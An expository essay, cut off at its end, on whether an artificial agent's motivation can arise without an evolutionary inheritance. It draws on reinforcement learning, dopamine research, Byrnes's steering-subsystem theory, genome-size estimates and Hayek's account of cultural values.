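# Whether an Artificial Agent's Motivation Can Be Built from Scratch or Must Be Inherited

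## The question and the terms it needs

Motivation is what makes an agent pursue some outcomes and avoid others. Natural selection gave people a nervous system that makes food pleasant and injury painful, and the societies they grow up in add many more motives. An artificial agent has no ancestors or childhood. Researchers in artificial intelligence, neuroscience and philosophy disagree about whether such an agent could still come to have goals of its own, and about how much of the human inheritance, if any, its makers would have to copy.

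Suppose a mathematician spends seven years on one proof. Most of her days end in failure, and she would carry on even if someone withdrew the prize money. Her ancestors did not have more children because they proved theorems, so her motivation to do mathematics must have arisen indirectly. Perhaps her inborn curiosity and desire for other people's respect became attached to the subject. Her teachers may have taught her to care about it, or she may have thought hard about what was worth doing and chosen it. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, also looks for proofs. It treats formal mathematics as a game, and according to Physics World its reward depends on getting correct proofs. Its designers gave it that goal. The dispute is over whether a machine could develop something like the mathematician's motivation without her history.

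### Reward, value and policy

Most of the argument uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. At each step the agent is in some situation, acts, and receives a number. This number is the reward signal, which indicates how good the present moment is and drives the agent's learning. In an animal, the counterpart is a neural signal. The reward function is the rule that sets the number for each situation. For a robot that collects empty cans, the function might give +1 for each can, −3 for a flat battery and 0 the rest of the time.

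The agent's policy specifies which action it takes in each situation. A good policy collects a lot of reward over the long run, and to find one the agent usually needs a value function, which is its own estimate of how much reward will follow from a given situation. Reward and value often differ. For someone with toothache, sitting in a dentist's chair brings little immediate reward but has high value because the treatment should relieve the pain.

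The value function starts out ignorant and improves by correcting its own errors. The standard rule, temporal-difference learning, is

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + a\,[R + \gamma V(s') - V(s)]$$

Here $s$ is the present situation, $s'$ is the next one, and $R$ is the reward received in between. The learning rate $a$ is a fraction between 0 and 1, and the discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. The bracket is the prediction error, which is what the agent received plus what it now expects, discounted by $\gamma$, minus what it expected before. If no further reward follows, $V(s')$ is zero and the rule simplifies to $V \leftarrow V + a(R - V)$, which moves the old estimate a fraction $a$ of the way towards $R$.

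Suppose a dog hears a sound, food follows one step later, and the trial ends. The food gives a reward of 1, $a$ is 0.5, and the sound starts with a value of 0. On the fourth trial, the experimenter withholds the food.

| Trial | Value of the sound before | Reward | Prediction error | Value of the sound after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
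| 4 (no food) | 0.875 | 0 | −0.875 | 0.4375 |

The sound gained value for the dog only because it predicted food, and it loses that value if food stops following it. Psychologists call the food a primary reward and the sound a secondary one.

Suppose the experimenter had instead kept giving food and, from the fourth trial on, had switched on a light before the sound. The light brings no reward itself, but it leads to the sound, whose value is 0.875. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, the light's value rises from 0 to 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.875), about 0.39, and on the next trial to about 0.62. Value spreads backwards from the food to the earlier events that predict it, which is how the first step of a long project can come to look attractive.

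In mammalian brains, the firing of neurons that release dopamine roughly matches the prediction error. Wolfram Schultz's laboratory recorded from these neurons in the 1980s and early 1990s and found that most fired in a burst when an unpredicted reward arrived. After training, the burst moved to the cue that predicted the reward, and if the reward then failed to arrive, firing dropped below its resting rate.

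### Ends, means and fitness

An end is something an agent wants for itself, and a means is something it wants only because it leads to an end. For the dog, food is the end, and the sound and the light are means. An innate drive is a part of the reward function that is present before learning, such as hunger, pain or curiosity. In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis reject the idea that children learn to explore because exploring has led to food, since children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to connect exploring with anything else.

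An acquired end is one that was not innate but became an end through learning. The sound is not an acquired end, because it loses its value once food stops following it. The mathematician's theorem seems to be one, since she carries on without the prize. But perhaps the prize never motivated her, and the theorem still serves some inborn end, such as curiosity, that she has not identified. Much of the disagreement about machines depends on which description of her is right.

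Fitness is different from all of these. It is the measure by which selection sorts whole lives or whole agents, and no animal can observe its own. An animal therefore cannot learn from fitness directly. Selection has instead favoured reward functions that pay for observable signs of it, such as a sweet taste. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, put this into a formal framework, in which a fitness function scores an agent's entire history while a reward function scores its moments. (The optimal reward function is then the one that gives a particular learner the highest expected fitness.)

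This picture has two nested processes. In the inner loop, an agent learns during a single lifetime. In the outer loop, a slower process, either natural selection or an engineer's search, selects the learner and its reward function. Singh and colleagues proposed that the outer loop would capture what holds across all the environments the agents might meet, such as their need for food, while the inner loop would capture particulars, such as where the food is.

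The same thing can be a means in the outer loop and an end in the inner one. Seeking sweetness helped the child's ancestors survive, but the child with a toffee just wants the toffee. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) points out that evolved reward functions often reward intermediate steps as well as final goals, because more frequent reward speeds up learning. But an agent that collects reward at an intermediate step may repeat that step forever. When people ask whether a machine could have ends, they mean the agent's own ends, regardless of why its maker built it.

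### Where the reward function comes from

Reinforcement learning takes a reward function as given. Singh and colleagues observe that its theory and algorithms work the same way whatever the source of the rewards, provided the rewards are bounded. They consider this a strength, because the same mathematics covers hunger and the effects of addictive drugs, but also a weakness, because it leaves unexplained why an agent has its particular reward function.

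The field's most general claims also leave open where motivation comes from. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that one can think of any goal as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Later work established five conditions on an agent's preferences that are necessary and sufficient for this to be true. Hadi reports in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning (David Abel)* that when David Abel of Google DeepMind spoke about the result in March 2026, someone asked what it implied about the origin of rewards. Abel answered that the hypothesis moves the problem to preferences, and that their origin is a separate question. The bolder "reward is enough" hypothesis of 2021, which *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) quotes, treats intelligence and all its abilities as serving the maximisation of reward, so it concerns what reward can produce once an agent has a reward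 to maximise.

In practice, the reward function comes from outside reinforcement learning theory. Hamidi and Deacon (2025) note in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* that engineers supply the reward function in artificial intelligence, whereas biologists trace it to evolution. Theories that derive reward from the body's need to keep its temperature or energy stores within limits come closer to an explanation, but they still rely on evolution to set the limits.

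Hamidi and Deacon also doubt that a single number can represent every goal. They consider an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk of death at or below 1 percent. A rich feeding ground carries a 2 percent risk, too high for the animal to feed only there, and a poor one carries none. Visiting each half the time brings the risk to exactly 1 percent and yields more food than the poor ground alone, so the animal prefers the mixture to either ground alone. No reward function can reproduce that ranking, because the expected reward of a mixture is an average of the two and can't exceed both. The objection seems sound for drives that work as hard limits. One can still use the vocabulary of reward to ask where drives come from, but an animal's "reward signal" is best read as shorthand for many signals.

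Every reward signal in an animal arises inside its body. Singh and colleagues stress that textbook diagrams are misleading on this point, because they usually show reward coming from the outside world. A slice of bread is an object, and the brain generates the reward signal in response to it. Barto and colleagues point out that this signal depends on how full the eater already is as well as on the food. The same is true of money and praise. So nobody can motivate an agent from nothing by offering it things. A prize would motivate a machine only if its reward function already rewarded prizes or something that prizes lead to.

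### Four readings of "from scratch"

People who argue over whether a machine could get motivation "from scratch" mean at least four different things by the phrase.

Philosophers tend to use "from scratch" in its most demanding sense, in which a mind with no ends at all reasons its way to some. At the start, such a mind may know a great deal, but nothing matters to it.

Others give the agent a few general drives at the start, usually including curiosity, and ask whether a full set of goals would develop from them. Barto and colleagues describe a version of curiosity that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in the early 1990s. The agent is rewarded for improving its predictions rather than simply for being correct, so it loses interest in what it has already mastered.

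To an engineer, "from scratch" may just mean that a designer or an automated search writes a reward function that does not copy human drives. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a standard example, in which a simulated walking body gains reward for surviving and moving forward and loses reward for control effort. This reward function contains nothing like shame or affection, but it is still a human product. Even when an AI model writes the reward function instead of a person, that model has typically been trained on internet-scale data.

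The last meaning concerns training data. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program for the board game Go, began with random settings and played 29 million games against itself over about 40 days. It then beat the strongest earlier program by 89 games to 11, without learning from any human games. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, expect future agents to learn mostly from their own experience in this way. David Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, on this idea. Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that it was valued at 5 billion dollars. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* quotes its aim of building a system that "self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". That aim concerns knowledge rather than ends, and it leaves open who writes the reward function. Freedom from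 human data also comes in degrees. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) grades sources of reward by how much human judgment they need. The most dependent require a person to supply an answer or a preference for every task. Others use an automatic evaluator that applies human criteria across many outputs. In the least dependent, the signal comes from the model itself, a stored reference or the observable results of an action.

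A position can be right on one of these readings and wrong on another. AlphaGo Zero learned from scratch in the sense that it used no human data, but its designers specified its only goal by scoring +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. So it doesn't refute the view that no machine can reason its way to a goal from nothing. Conversely, an engineer could copy hunger and fear into a robot as faithfully as possible and then train it without any human data.

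People often add two further conditions to the argument without separating them: that one mind does the work, and that it does so in a short time. Evolution took an immense number of lives and a very long time. A computer can run thousands of simulated lives in an afternoon, which is fast but uses many agents. A single machine that learned for centuries would be one mind, but slow. Hamidi and Deacon discuss theories in which patterns of neural activity copy themselves, vary and compete inside one brain, so that selection among reward functions could happen within a lifetime. If something like that is right, one mind might do part of evolution's job, but this remains a hypothesis about brains and does not settle how long the job would take.

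There are four competing positions on this question. On the evolutionary view, learning alone cannot create ends, so an agent needs innate drives like those that genes build into a steering part of the human brain, separate from the part that learns. Those who stress culture think people acquire much of their motivation from other people, and that an artificial agent might do so in a similar way. A third group thinks an agent can develop the rest of its motivation from a few general drives, given enough experience. Rationalists hold that a mind can reach new ends by thinking about what is worth wanting.

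## The view that motivation has to come from evolution

### The defeat of drive reduction

On the evolutionary view, everything a person wants traces back to reward machinery that genes build. Psychologists once thought this machinery was very small. Clark Hull of Yale University set out the best-known theory of that kind in *Principles of Behavior* (1943). Bodily needs such as hunger, thirst and pain create drives, and an animal learns to repeat whatever reduces one. Hull wrote the strength of the tendency to act as a product:

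$$E = D \times H$$

Here $D$ is the present drive and $H$ is the strength of the habit, which grows each time the act reduces a drive. Because the two multiply, an animal with no drive does nothing, however well it has learned the task. The animal can come to want other things only by association, as the dog in the earlier example came to value the sound that preceded its food.

Harry Harlow's monkeys did not fit this. In 1950 Harlow, Margaret Harlow and Donald Meyer reported leaving a mechanical puzzle of pins and hooks in the cages of four rhesus monkeys for twelve days, with no reward for opening it. The monkeys took it apart repeatedly and got better at it, and in later tests they far outdid four monkeys that had not practised. When the experimenters put food in the puzzle, the practised monkeys got worse. In 1953 Robert Butler, who worked with Harlow, showed that monkeys in a closed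 box would learn which of two coloured panels to push when the only reward was a short look at the room outside.

The monkeys kept handling things when no food came, whereas secondary rewards fade without food. This counts against a possible defense of Hull, that handling had become a secondary reward because the monkeys had often eaten while doing it. Harlow's work on infant monkeys gave more direct evidence against this defense. In 1958 he gave eight newborn monkeys two artificial mothers, one of bare wire and one with a cloth cover. For four of them, only the wire mother gave milk. Those four drank from the wire mother but spent most of the day on the cloth one. If love of the mother were a learned association with food, they should have preferred the wire mother.

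In 1966, Daniel Berlyne, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, made the general argument in *Science* that exploration starts too early for hunger, thirst or pain to have taught it. Barto and colleagues later made the same argument about children. Theorists could still save Hull's theory by adding drives to explore, handle things and seek soft contact, and that is roughly what happened. Hull's list of drives was too short, but his claim that drive multiplies habit survived because nobody had shown an animal acting with no drive at all.

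### Why there are so many drives

John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who helped to found evolutionary psychology in the 1980s, argued that learning could not supply drives that an animal lacked. Experience can teach an animal what leads to what, but not which results to want, because nothing in its surroundings marks an outcome as good or bad for its genes.

Tooby and Cosmides closely studied the aversion to sex between siblings. Such sex can harm the health of the resulting children, but a person would have to compare many families over generations to discover this. Most people find the idea disgusting anyway. In 2007, Tooby, Cosmides and Debra Lieberman reported that two cues predict how strong the disgust is: having seen one's own mother care for the other person as a newborn, and the number of years spent living together. The same cues predict how much people will do for a sibling. Neither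 cue proves kinship, so both can mislead. For example, unrelated children who grew up together in the communal nurseries of Israeli kibbutzim hardly ever married each other.

Tooby and Cosmides described animals as "adaptation-executers" rather than fitness maximisers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, applied the idea to human values in a 2007 essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*. Natural selection had a single criterion, the number of gene copies that reach later generations, but it could act only by favouring separate wants that had tended to raise that number, such as wants for food, sex, friends and novelty. People already had these wants by the time they understood fitness, and their use of contraception shows that they did not replace them with a wish for as many descendants as possible. Yudkowsky held that human values consist of these wants left by selection, and he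 inferred that a machine without this history would not come to share them just by being intelligent.

### A part that learns and a part that steers

None of this explains how genes get wants into a brain. The most detailed proposal comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute. His *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) sorts the parts of the brain by whether they learn from scratch.

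More than 90 percent of the human brain's volume learns from scratch. This learning subsystem includes the cortex, the hippocampus, the amygdala, the cerebellum and the striatum (a deep structure that receives much of the brain's dopamine). Genes fix its learning rules and overall layout, but its adjustable connections start at random, so its early output is useless to the animal. The rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, forms the steering subsystem, whose logic genes specify in detail. Byrnes compares it to "business logic", the programmer's term for code that spells out specific rules, such as which forms a company in Texas must attach to its tax return. One group of hypothalamic neurons appears to work like this. When the body is short of food, these neurons produce hunger, make getting food rewarding, and reduce fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain.

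The steering subsystem's outputs include the reward signals that train the learning subsystem. Byrnes uses this to explain why a squirrel's cortex learns to bury nuts while a human cortex learns to get along with people, even though both run similar learning algorithms.

The steering subsystem needs its own senses. A dark shape expanding in the upper part of a mouse's view is often a diving bird, and mice have an innate circuit that makes them run from it. Genes could not wire that circuit to the visual cortex, because the cortex learns its patterns during life and the neurons that come to represent "bird" differ between mice. The circuit instead gets its input from the superior colliculus, a small visual area in the brainstem that works from birth using fixed and rather crude rules.

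Byrnes divides the brain by kind of computation, not by evolutionary age. His scheme resembles the old "triune brain" theory, which described a mammalian brain stacked on top of a reptilian one, but he calls that theory rubbish. The earliest vertebrates already had forerunners of both his subsystems, and fruit flies have something similar.

### How genes could reach a learned concept

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, described the main difficulty in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025. A desire for food that smells good is easy to explain, since genes can connect dopamine neurons to a smell sensor. But people also care deeply about their standing with others, and Sutskever felt strongly that this desire is innate. Because no sensor detects standing, a large part of the brain has to work it out from many pieces of information. He knew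 of no good hypothesis about how evolution had made people care about the result.

He guessed that genes might specify a location in the cortex where activity counts as rewarding. He rejected this because some children lose half their brain to surgery, and the usual regions then all develop in the remaining half, so the locations can't be fixed.

Byrnes calls this a version of the symbol grounding problem, the question in cognitive science of how symbols come to be about things. Suppose a woman tells a colleague that she has read his book twice. The pattern of neural activity in his cortex that represents "she admires me" formed during his life from what he learned about her, books and compliments. No gene can specify a connection from that pattern to a reward circuit, because the pattern's location in his cortex isn't fixed until he learns it. Saying that he learns the connection is not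 a full explanation, because learning needs an error signal and something must supply it.

Byrnes's answer is that crude innate detectors supply the error signal. A detector in the steering subsystem responds to a few simple features and triggers an innate reaction. A small circuit in the learning subsystem, which Byrnes calls a short-term predictor or thought assessor, learns which of the cortex's learned concepts predict that reaction. Its output runs back to the steering subsystem and can trigger the reaction without the detector.

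Fear of spiders shows how the parts work together. Something small, dark and quick moves at the edge of a girl's view. Her superior colliculus detects the motion and her brainstem triggers a jolt of alarm. The detector makes mistakes, and a centipede would also have set it off. The reaction also turns her eyes and attention to the spot, so she stops thinking about a pop song and starts thinking about the spider. The predictor learns from whatever is in her mind at that moment, so without this shift she would learn to fear the song.

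Suppose a predictor of alarm adds up one weight for each active concept, and each experience corrects every active weight by a quarter of the error. Alarm counts as 1 and no alarm as 0. When someone is alarmed by a spider in the cellar, the weights of "spider" and "cellar" rise from 0 to 0.25 each. On their next visit the cellar is empty, so the predictor outputs 0.25 when the correct value is 0, and the weight of "cellar" drops to about 0.19. Then they find a spider in the garden. The output is 0.25, the error is 0.75, and the weight of "spider" rises to about 0.44. With more experience, the weight of "spider" stays high and the weights of the places fall toward 0.

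After that, a friend who says "there's a spider on your back" can frighten her, even though her colliculus has not detected one. Byrnes adds that this predictor learns only while she is paying attention to what she sees, so hearing or reading about spiders does not reduce her fear, even when no spider appears.

### From spiders to admiration

Social wants are harder to explain because they depend on what someone else feels. Byrnes offers an account of them in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), using the desire to be liked and admired as his main case. He thinks this desire is innate because small children show it even when they have nothing practical to gain, it seems to occur in every culture, and some psychopaths nearly lack it. He also notes that learning that Tom Hanks secretly thought well of him would please him more than learning that an obscure official did, even if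 the official could do more for him.

His proposed circuit works roughly as follows when a friend, Zoe, looks up and smiles at a man.

- Innate detectors for faces and eye contact switch on a general signal for the presence of another person.
- For a fraction of a second, that signal draws his attention away from his own bodily feelings. The cortical areas that normally represent those feelings then settle on whatever fits the rest of his thought, which is now about Zoe. They represent pleasure, since she looks pleased.
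- A predictor that learned from his own pleasures responds to this pattern. The steering subsystem therefore receives a "pleasure" signal together with the signal for another person, and the combination marks the pleasure as hers.
- If the steering subsystem currently classes her as a friend, the result is reward. If it classes her as an enemy, the sign flips. The more the encounter seems to matter, the larger the effect.

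This alone would only make him want Zoe to be happy. But the circuit is most active when she has just made eye contact, which is also when she is thinking about him. The same thing happens when somebody turns to face him or calls his name. Over many such moments, the reward comes mostly from other people being pleased with him. The compassion circuit therefore also produces a wish for admiration, without a separate detector for it.

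One testable consequence of the account is that a person who reacts little to distant voices or faces but strongly to eye contact should care more about admiration relative to compassion. Byrnes suggests that the reverse holds for many autistic people, who notice others readily but find eye contact overwhelming. He regards the two subsystems, the innate detectors, and the predictors as solid. He considers the circuit for compassion and admiration speculative and oversimplified, and he can only guess where in the hypothalamus the signal for another person might be. No experiment has yet tested the circuit as a whole.

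Adam Marblestone, who heads the research organisation Convergent Research and used to work at Google DeepMind, thinks Byrnes has answered Sutskever. In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, he told Patel that genes do not have to specify which neurons represent "important scientist", because those neurons can be identified by how they help to predict an innate reaction such as shame. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Marblestone reports Byrnes's proposal that a brain may have hundreds or thousands of such predictors, but says the theory is far from validated in its details.

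Byrnes draws some of his evidence from animals with simpler brains. A young songbird memorises an adult's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches the memorised song, so the reward signal depends on something the bird learned. The same circuits suppress the error signal when the bird sings to a mate. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send signals to different compartments of their learning centre, as one would expect if each kind trained its own predictor. Both findings fit his general scheme, but they don't show that human social wants work this way.

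### Regions that copy and regions that diversify

If genes specify the steering subsystem rule by rule, its anatomy should differ from that of brain regions that learn. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, argue that it does. They draw on recent atlases that classify mouse brain cells by their active genes. The cortex and cerebellum contain most of the neurons but relatively few cell types, in much the same mix throughout. The hypothalamus, brainstem and neighbouring deep structures have the greatest variety of types.

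Chen and Macosko interpret this as two ways for brain regions to grow. A learning region grows by copying the same module, much as engineers enlarge a neural network by adding layers. The human line doubled the size of its cortex relative to chimpanzees within about 6 million years, mostly by copying. A steering region grows by adding new, specialised cell types, because circuits for thirst and nausea have little in common. In rodents, stimulating particular groups of steering cells can produce thirst, itch, nausea or something like the experience of isolation. Surgeons have provoked despair and shame in patients by stimulating the midbrain or hypothalamus.

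The atlases are strong evidence that evolution put most of its specialised wiring into the old, deep parts of the brain, but weaker evidence about rewards. Swallowing, one of Chen and Macosko's own examples of steering logic, requires precise timing of dozens of muscles but is not a reward. An unknown share of the cell types must serve reflexes, breathing and other basic bodily functions. Chen and Macosko's paper is also not independent support for Byrnes's interpretation, since they credit him with inspiring the idea of the two subsystems and thank him for help with the writing.

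### How much a genome could hold

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each can take one of four values and so carries two bits, which makes about 775 megabytes in total. *Evolution could encode the brain in DNA* corrects the figure of 3 gigabytes that Patel gave in his conversation with Marblestone. A human brain has very roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, which at one byte each would fill about 130,000 times as much space as the genome. Genes therefore cannot list the connections of an adult brain, and can at most encode rules for growing and training one.

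Much of the genome probably does nothing. The biologist Dan Graur estimated that no more than 25 percent of it is functional, according to the University of Houston's *New Limits to Functional Portion of Human Genome Reported*. That leaves at most about 194 megabytes for the body and brain together.

Rewards might account for only a small part of that. In a comment on *The heritability of human values*, Byrnes guessed that describing the innate reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of simplified code, while describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions. At 50 characters a line, 10,000 lines come to half a megabyte, about a quarter of one percent of Graur's maximum. Patel suggested only a thousand lines. The description of an adult's wants would take up between 50 megabytes and 50 gigabytes, and the upper figure is about 65 times the size of the genome.

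This estimate is rough. Marblestone had no figure when Patel asked how many bases the reward circuitry takes, and genes do not store code in lines. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome's Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* (2026) describes the genome as neither a blueprint nor an algorithm. But even if a line of reward logic took a hundred times as much space in DNA as in text, the total would be 50 megabytes, which would still fit, though tightly.

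Evolution's contribution to human motivation could be quite short to write down, and most of the detail in what people want must come from learning. Byrnes gives the example of a man who likes a certain brand of chocolate and the Charles River. The man has no gene for liking the river, but he may have genes that shape his sense of beauty, and perhaps he had his first kiss there. Even a short description of what evolution contributes can be very hard to find.

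### Intellect without motivation

If wanting depends on separate machinery, then damage to it should produce a creature that can still perceive and learn but no longer acts. Qun-Yong Zhou and Richard Palmiter came close to this in 1995 with mice that could not make dopamine. They deleted the gene for tyrosine hydroxylase, an enzyme that produces dopamine's precursor, L-DOPA. According to the review *Reward circuitry dysfunction in psychiatric and neurodevelopmental disorders and genetic syndromes*, the newborn mice seemed normal, but they then ate and moved less and less, and died at about three weeks. Doses of L-DOPA that raised dopamine in the striatum to only 10 percent of its normal level restored normal feeding and kept them alive.

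According to *Mechanisms of Body Weight Fluctuations in Parkinson's Disease*, these mice still clearly prefer sugar to plain water, and researchers distinguish such "liking" from the "wanting" that dopamine supports. Siobhan Robinson, Palmiter and colleagues concluded from maze tests in 2005 that mice without dopamine can also learn about rewards but fail to pursue them. In Hull's terms, $H$ is intact and $D$ is close to zero.

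Some of the starvation in dopamine-deficient mice may be a motor problem, because dopamine is necessary for movement as well as for motivation. A later paper, *Light/dark phase-dependent spontaneous activity is maintained in dopamine-deficient mice* (2017), reports that after 72 hours without L-DOPA, the mice still started feeding about as often as normal mice but ate less. They also had trouble with hard pellets, so the experimenters gave them a soft gel.

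The best-known human case is a patient whom Paul Eslinger and the neurologist Antonio Damasio described in 1985 as EVR, and whom Damasio later made famous as "Elliot" in *Descartes' Error* (1994). When he was 35, surgeons operating on a brain tumour removed parts of his frontal lobes above the eyes and along the midline. Eight years later his measured intelligence was still in the superior range, but he had lost his job, gone bankrupt in a venture with a disreputable partner, and divorced twice. He could spend hours choosing a restaurant, comparing seating plans, menus and management and driving round to see how busy each one was, and still not decide. In the laboratory he could list good solutions to social problems, but said he still wouldn't know what to do. Damasio also found him emotionally flat, and concluded that feelings have to mark some options as good or bad before reasoning can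 end in a choice.

Other researchers have found weaknesses in that conclusion. Damasio's group supported it with a card game in which patients with similar damage kept choosing decks that paid well at first but lost money overall. Healthy players began to sweat slightly before a risky choice, and Damasio's group believed this signal guided them before they consciously knew which decks were bad. Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned players more carefully in 2004 and found that they usually did know. In 2005, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards so that the bad decks showed their losses from the start, and patients with this damage then played normally. In the original game, they may have had trouble changing their minds after early wins. Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess had also described patients with frontal injuries in 1991 who did well on intelligence tests but struggled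 with simple errands. These patients seemed to have trouble planning and keeping several aims in mind.

EVR is also an awkward example for Byrnes's version of the evolutionary view. The surgeons did not remove his hypothalamus or brainstem, and he still had wants, since he went into business and remarried. He seems to have lost some of the learned machinery that applies wants to particular choices. The mice are better evidence, but they too lost a connection between reward and action, since they could still enjoy sugar. Both cases show that a mind can know a good deal without acting on it, but they do not show what would happen to a mind that had never had any innate drives.

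### The objection that genes cannot reach human values

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, used the symbol grounding problem to argue against the whole approach in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). Engineers who want an artificial neural network to value trees can't write a reward that depends on the network's concept of "tree", because they can't say in advance where in the trained network that concept will be. Turner argued that the genome likewise can't specify where in the brain concepts like "death" or "someone is cheating me" will be. He concluded that evolution never solved this problem, so genes have no direct access to most human concepts. He chose this over two other possibilities, that evolution solved it in a way engineers can copy or in a way they can't.

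Like Sutskever three years later, Turner considered whether concepts might form in predictable places in the brain, and rejected the idea on similar grounds. People blind from birth care about others, even though the functional areas of their cortex develop very differently. Turner put the probability that genes detect thoughts about others at under 4 percent. He raised it to about 8 percent after a conversation with another researcher, then lowered it to 3 percent.

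Turner accepted that innate rewards exist and that genes can attach reward to anything with a fixed place in the senses, such as the outline of a cute face. In his view, these simple rewards and a learning brain together produce the rest of human motivation.

One commenter on the essay argued that animals had working systems for controlling hunger, fear and mating long before a large cortex evolved, and that the cortex then learned partly by predicting the signals those systems send from the body. A stranger with a knife therefore sets off the old chemistry of fear without the genes having to specify the concept "dangerous stranger". Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that it applies to abstract concepts. Another commenter pointed to imprinting, in which a chick follows whatever large moving thing is near it after hatching and its brain then learns the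 details. The genes need only a crude stand-in for "mother", which is why chicks can imprint on humans. Turner answered that imprinting begins with things a chick can see, and he still wanted to know what the stand-in could be for a concept such as cheating.

Byrnes's circuit for admiration starts from visible things, such as faces and eye contact, and uses the brain's model of its own feelings to respond to someone else's. By his account, social instincts can respond directly only to what other people seem to feel, not to what they see or believe. The thought "He is cheating me" would therefore have to motivate someone indirectly, for instance through the anger and contempt that go with it.

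I think Turner and Byrnes disagree less than the essay's title suggests. Turner's argument rules out a direct connection from a gene to a concept, but Byrnes does not propose one. Both think that genes fix a stand-in and that learning turns it into a want directed at a concept. They disagree about how elaborate the stand-ins are.

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argued against Turner's position in *The heritability of human values*. Genes build hearts and retinas without being able to inspect the finished organ, he argued, so they could build values too. Twin studies find that values are partly heritable and that the heritability of behavioural traits rises with age, which is odd if upbringing is the main influence. Quintin Pope, who developed these ideas with Turner, replied that they concern only how genes can act, and guessed that genes account for about half of the variation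 in people's values. Byrnes finds the rise with age unsurprising, because a child whose innate rewards would incline her to authoritarian politics can't act on that inclination until she meets authoritarian ideas, and adults have had time to find the ways of living that suit their reward functions.

### Whether the drives must be human ones

The case for some innate reward function is strong. An animal or machine that learns from reward needs a reward signal it did not learn, because it can't learn which outcomes to want from observation. Chen and Macosko compare the steering subsystem to the rule that scores wins and losses for the chess program AlphaZero. All of AlphaZero's strategy follows from that rule.

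That comparison also shows that the argument leaves the content of the rewards largely open, since AlphaZero has no hunger, shame or friends. Byrnes divides the possible contents of a steering subsystem into those that general intelligence needs, those that humans merely happen to have, and everything else a programmer could think of. He tentatively puts curiosity in the first group, and believes that a machine might need it only early on. Once a machine knows enough to look for a better solar cell, it will seek new information because that helps, whether or not it is innately curious. He also suspects that a learner needs an innate pull towards people and language, because curiosity alone might leave it studying the shapes of clouds forever.

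Byrnes classes love, guilt, loyalty and the sense of fairness as drives that humans merely happen to have. His evidence is that some highly capable sociopaths seem to lack several of the usual social instincts and still understand the world, themselves and other people. He expects developers to build machines with drives unlike any animal's, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance, unless someone works out how human social instincts operate and persuades developers to include them. He considers such machines dangerous but possible.

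A defender of the stronger claim could say that a single drive like AlphaZero's works only in a game, and that an agent in the open world needs many drives that check one another. Chen and Macosko suggest something similar when they attribute some of current AI's problems to overly simple objectives. This is a reasonable argument for a rich reward function, but it doesn't show that the function should contain the particular drives that natural selection happened to give a social primate, unless the aim is a machine that cares about people the way people do.

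## The view that culture supplies much of what people want

If genes supply only a short list of drives, most of what an adult wants must come from somewhere else. No innate drive is aimed at fasting in Lent or repaying a loan to a stranger, yet people do both even when it is hard, and feel guilty when they fail. Those who stress culture think that many such motives come from traditions that people adopt from one another and that nobody planned.

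### Hayek's third source

In "The Three Sources of Human Values", the epilogue to *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1982), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that culture supplies much of what people want. He was answering the sociobiologist G. E. Pugh, who recognised only primary values, which are genetic, and secondary values, which are products of rational thought. Hayek thought this left out the most important kind, the rules of conduct that people learn from others, that no one invented, and whose purpose people usually don't understand.

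Hayek's account starts with small bands of fifteen to forty people, who defended a territory and shared food roughly according to need. Humans and their forerunners lived this way for perhaps 50,000 generations, and their instincts fit that life. Then a few people broke the rules for their own advantage, for example by bartering with outsiders or lending money at interest. They had no idea that this would benefit the community. But the groups that adopted these habits prospered and grew, perhaps more by attracting outsiders than by having more children, and later members learned the habits as the proper way to behave. Hayek concluded that "what has made men good is neither nature nor reason but tradition."

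On this account, a modern person's values have three layers, with instincts at the bottom, the remains of many successive traditions above them, and a thin layer of deliberately chosen rules on top. These layers conflict. For example, a merchant who ships grain to strangers while his neighbour goes short is following a learned rule against an older impulse to share. Hayek thought that demands for social justice were a return of this impulse, and he used this to argue against socialism. Someone can reject his argument against socialism and still accept that values have these three sources.

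Hayek admitted that his history was conjectural, because almost no evidence survives of the rules that early groups followed. He also said little about how a group's rule becomes something that one person wants. He allowed that perhaps the only innate part is "the fear of the frown" and other signs of disapproval, which his opponents can use against him.

### Learned rules and the minds that learn them

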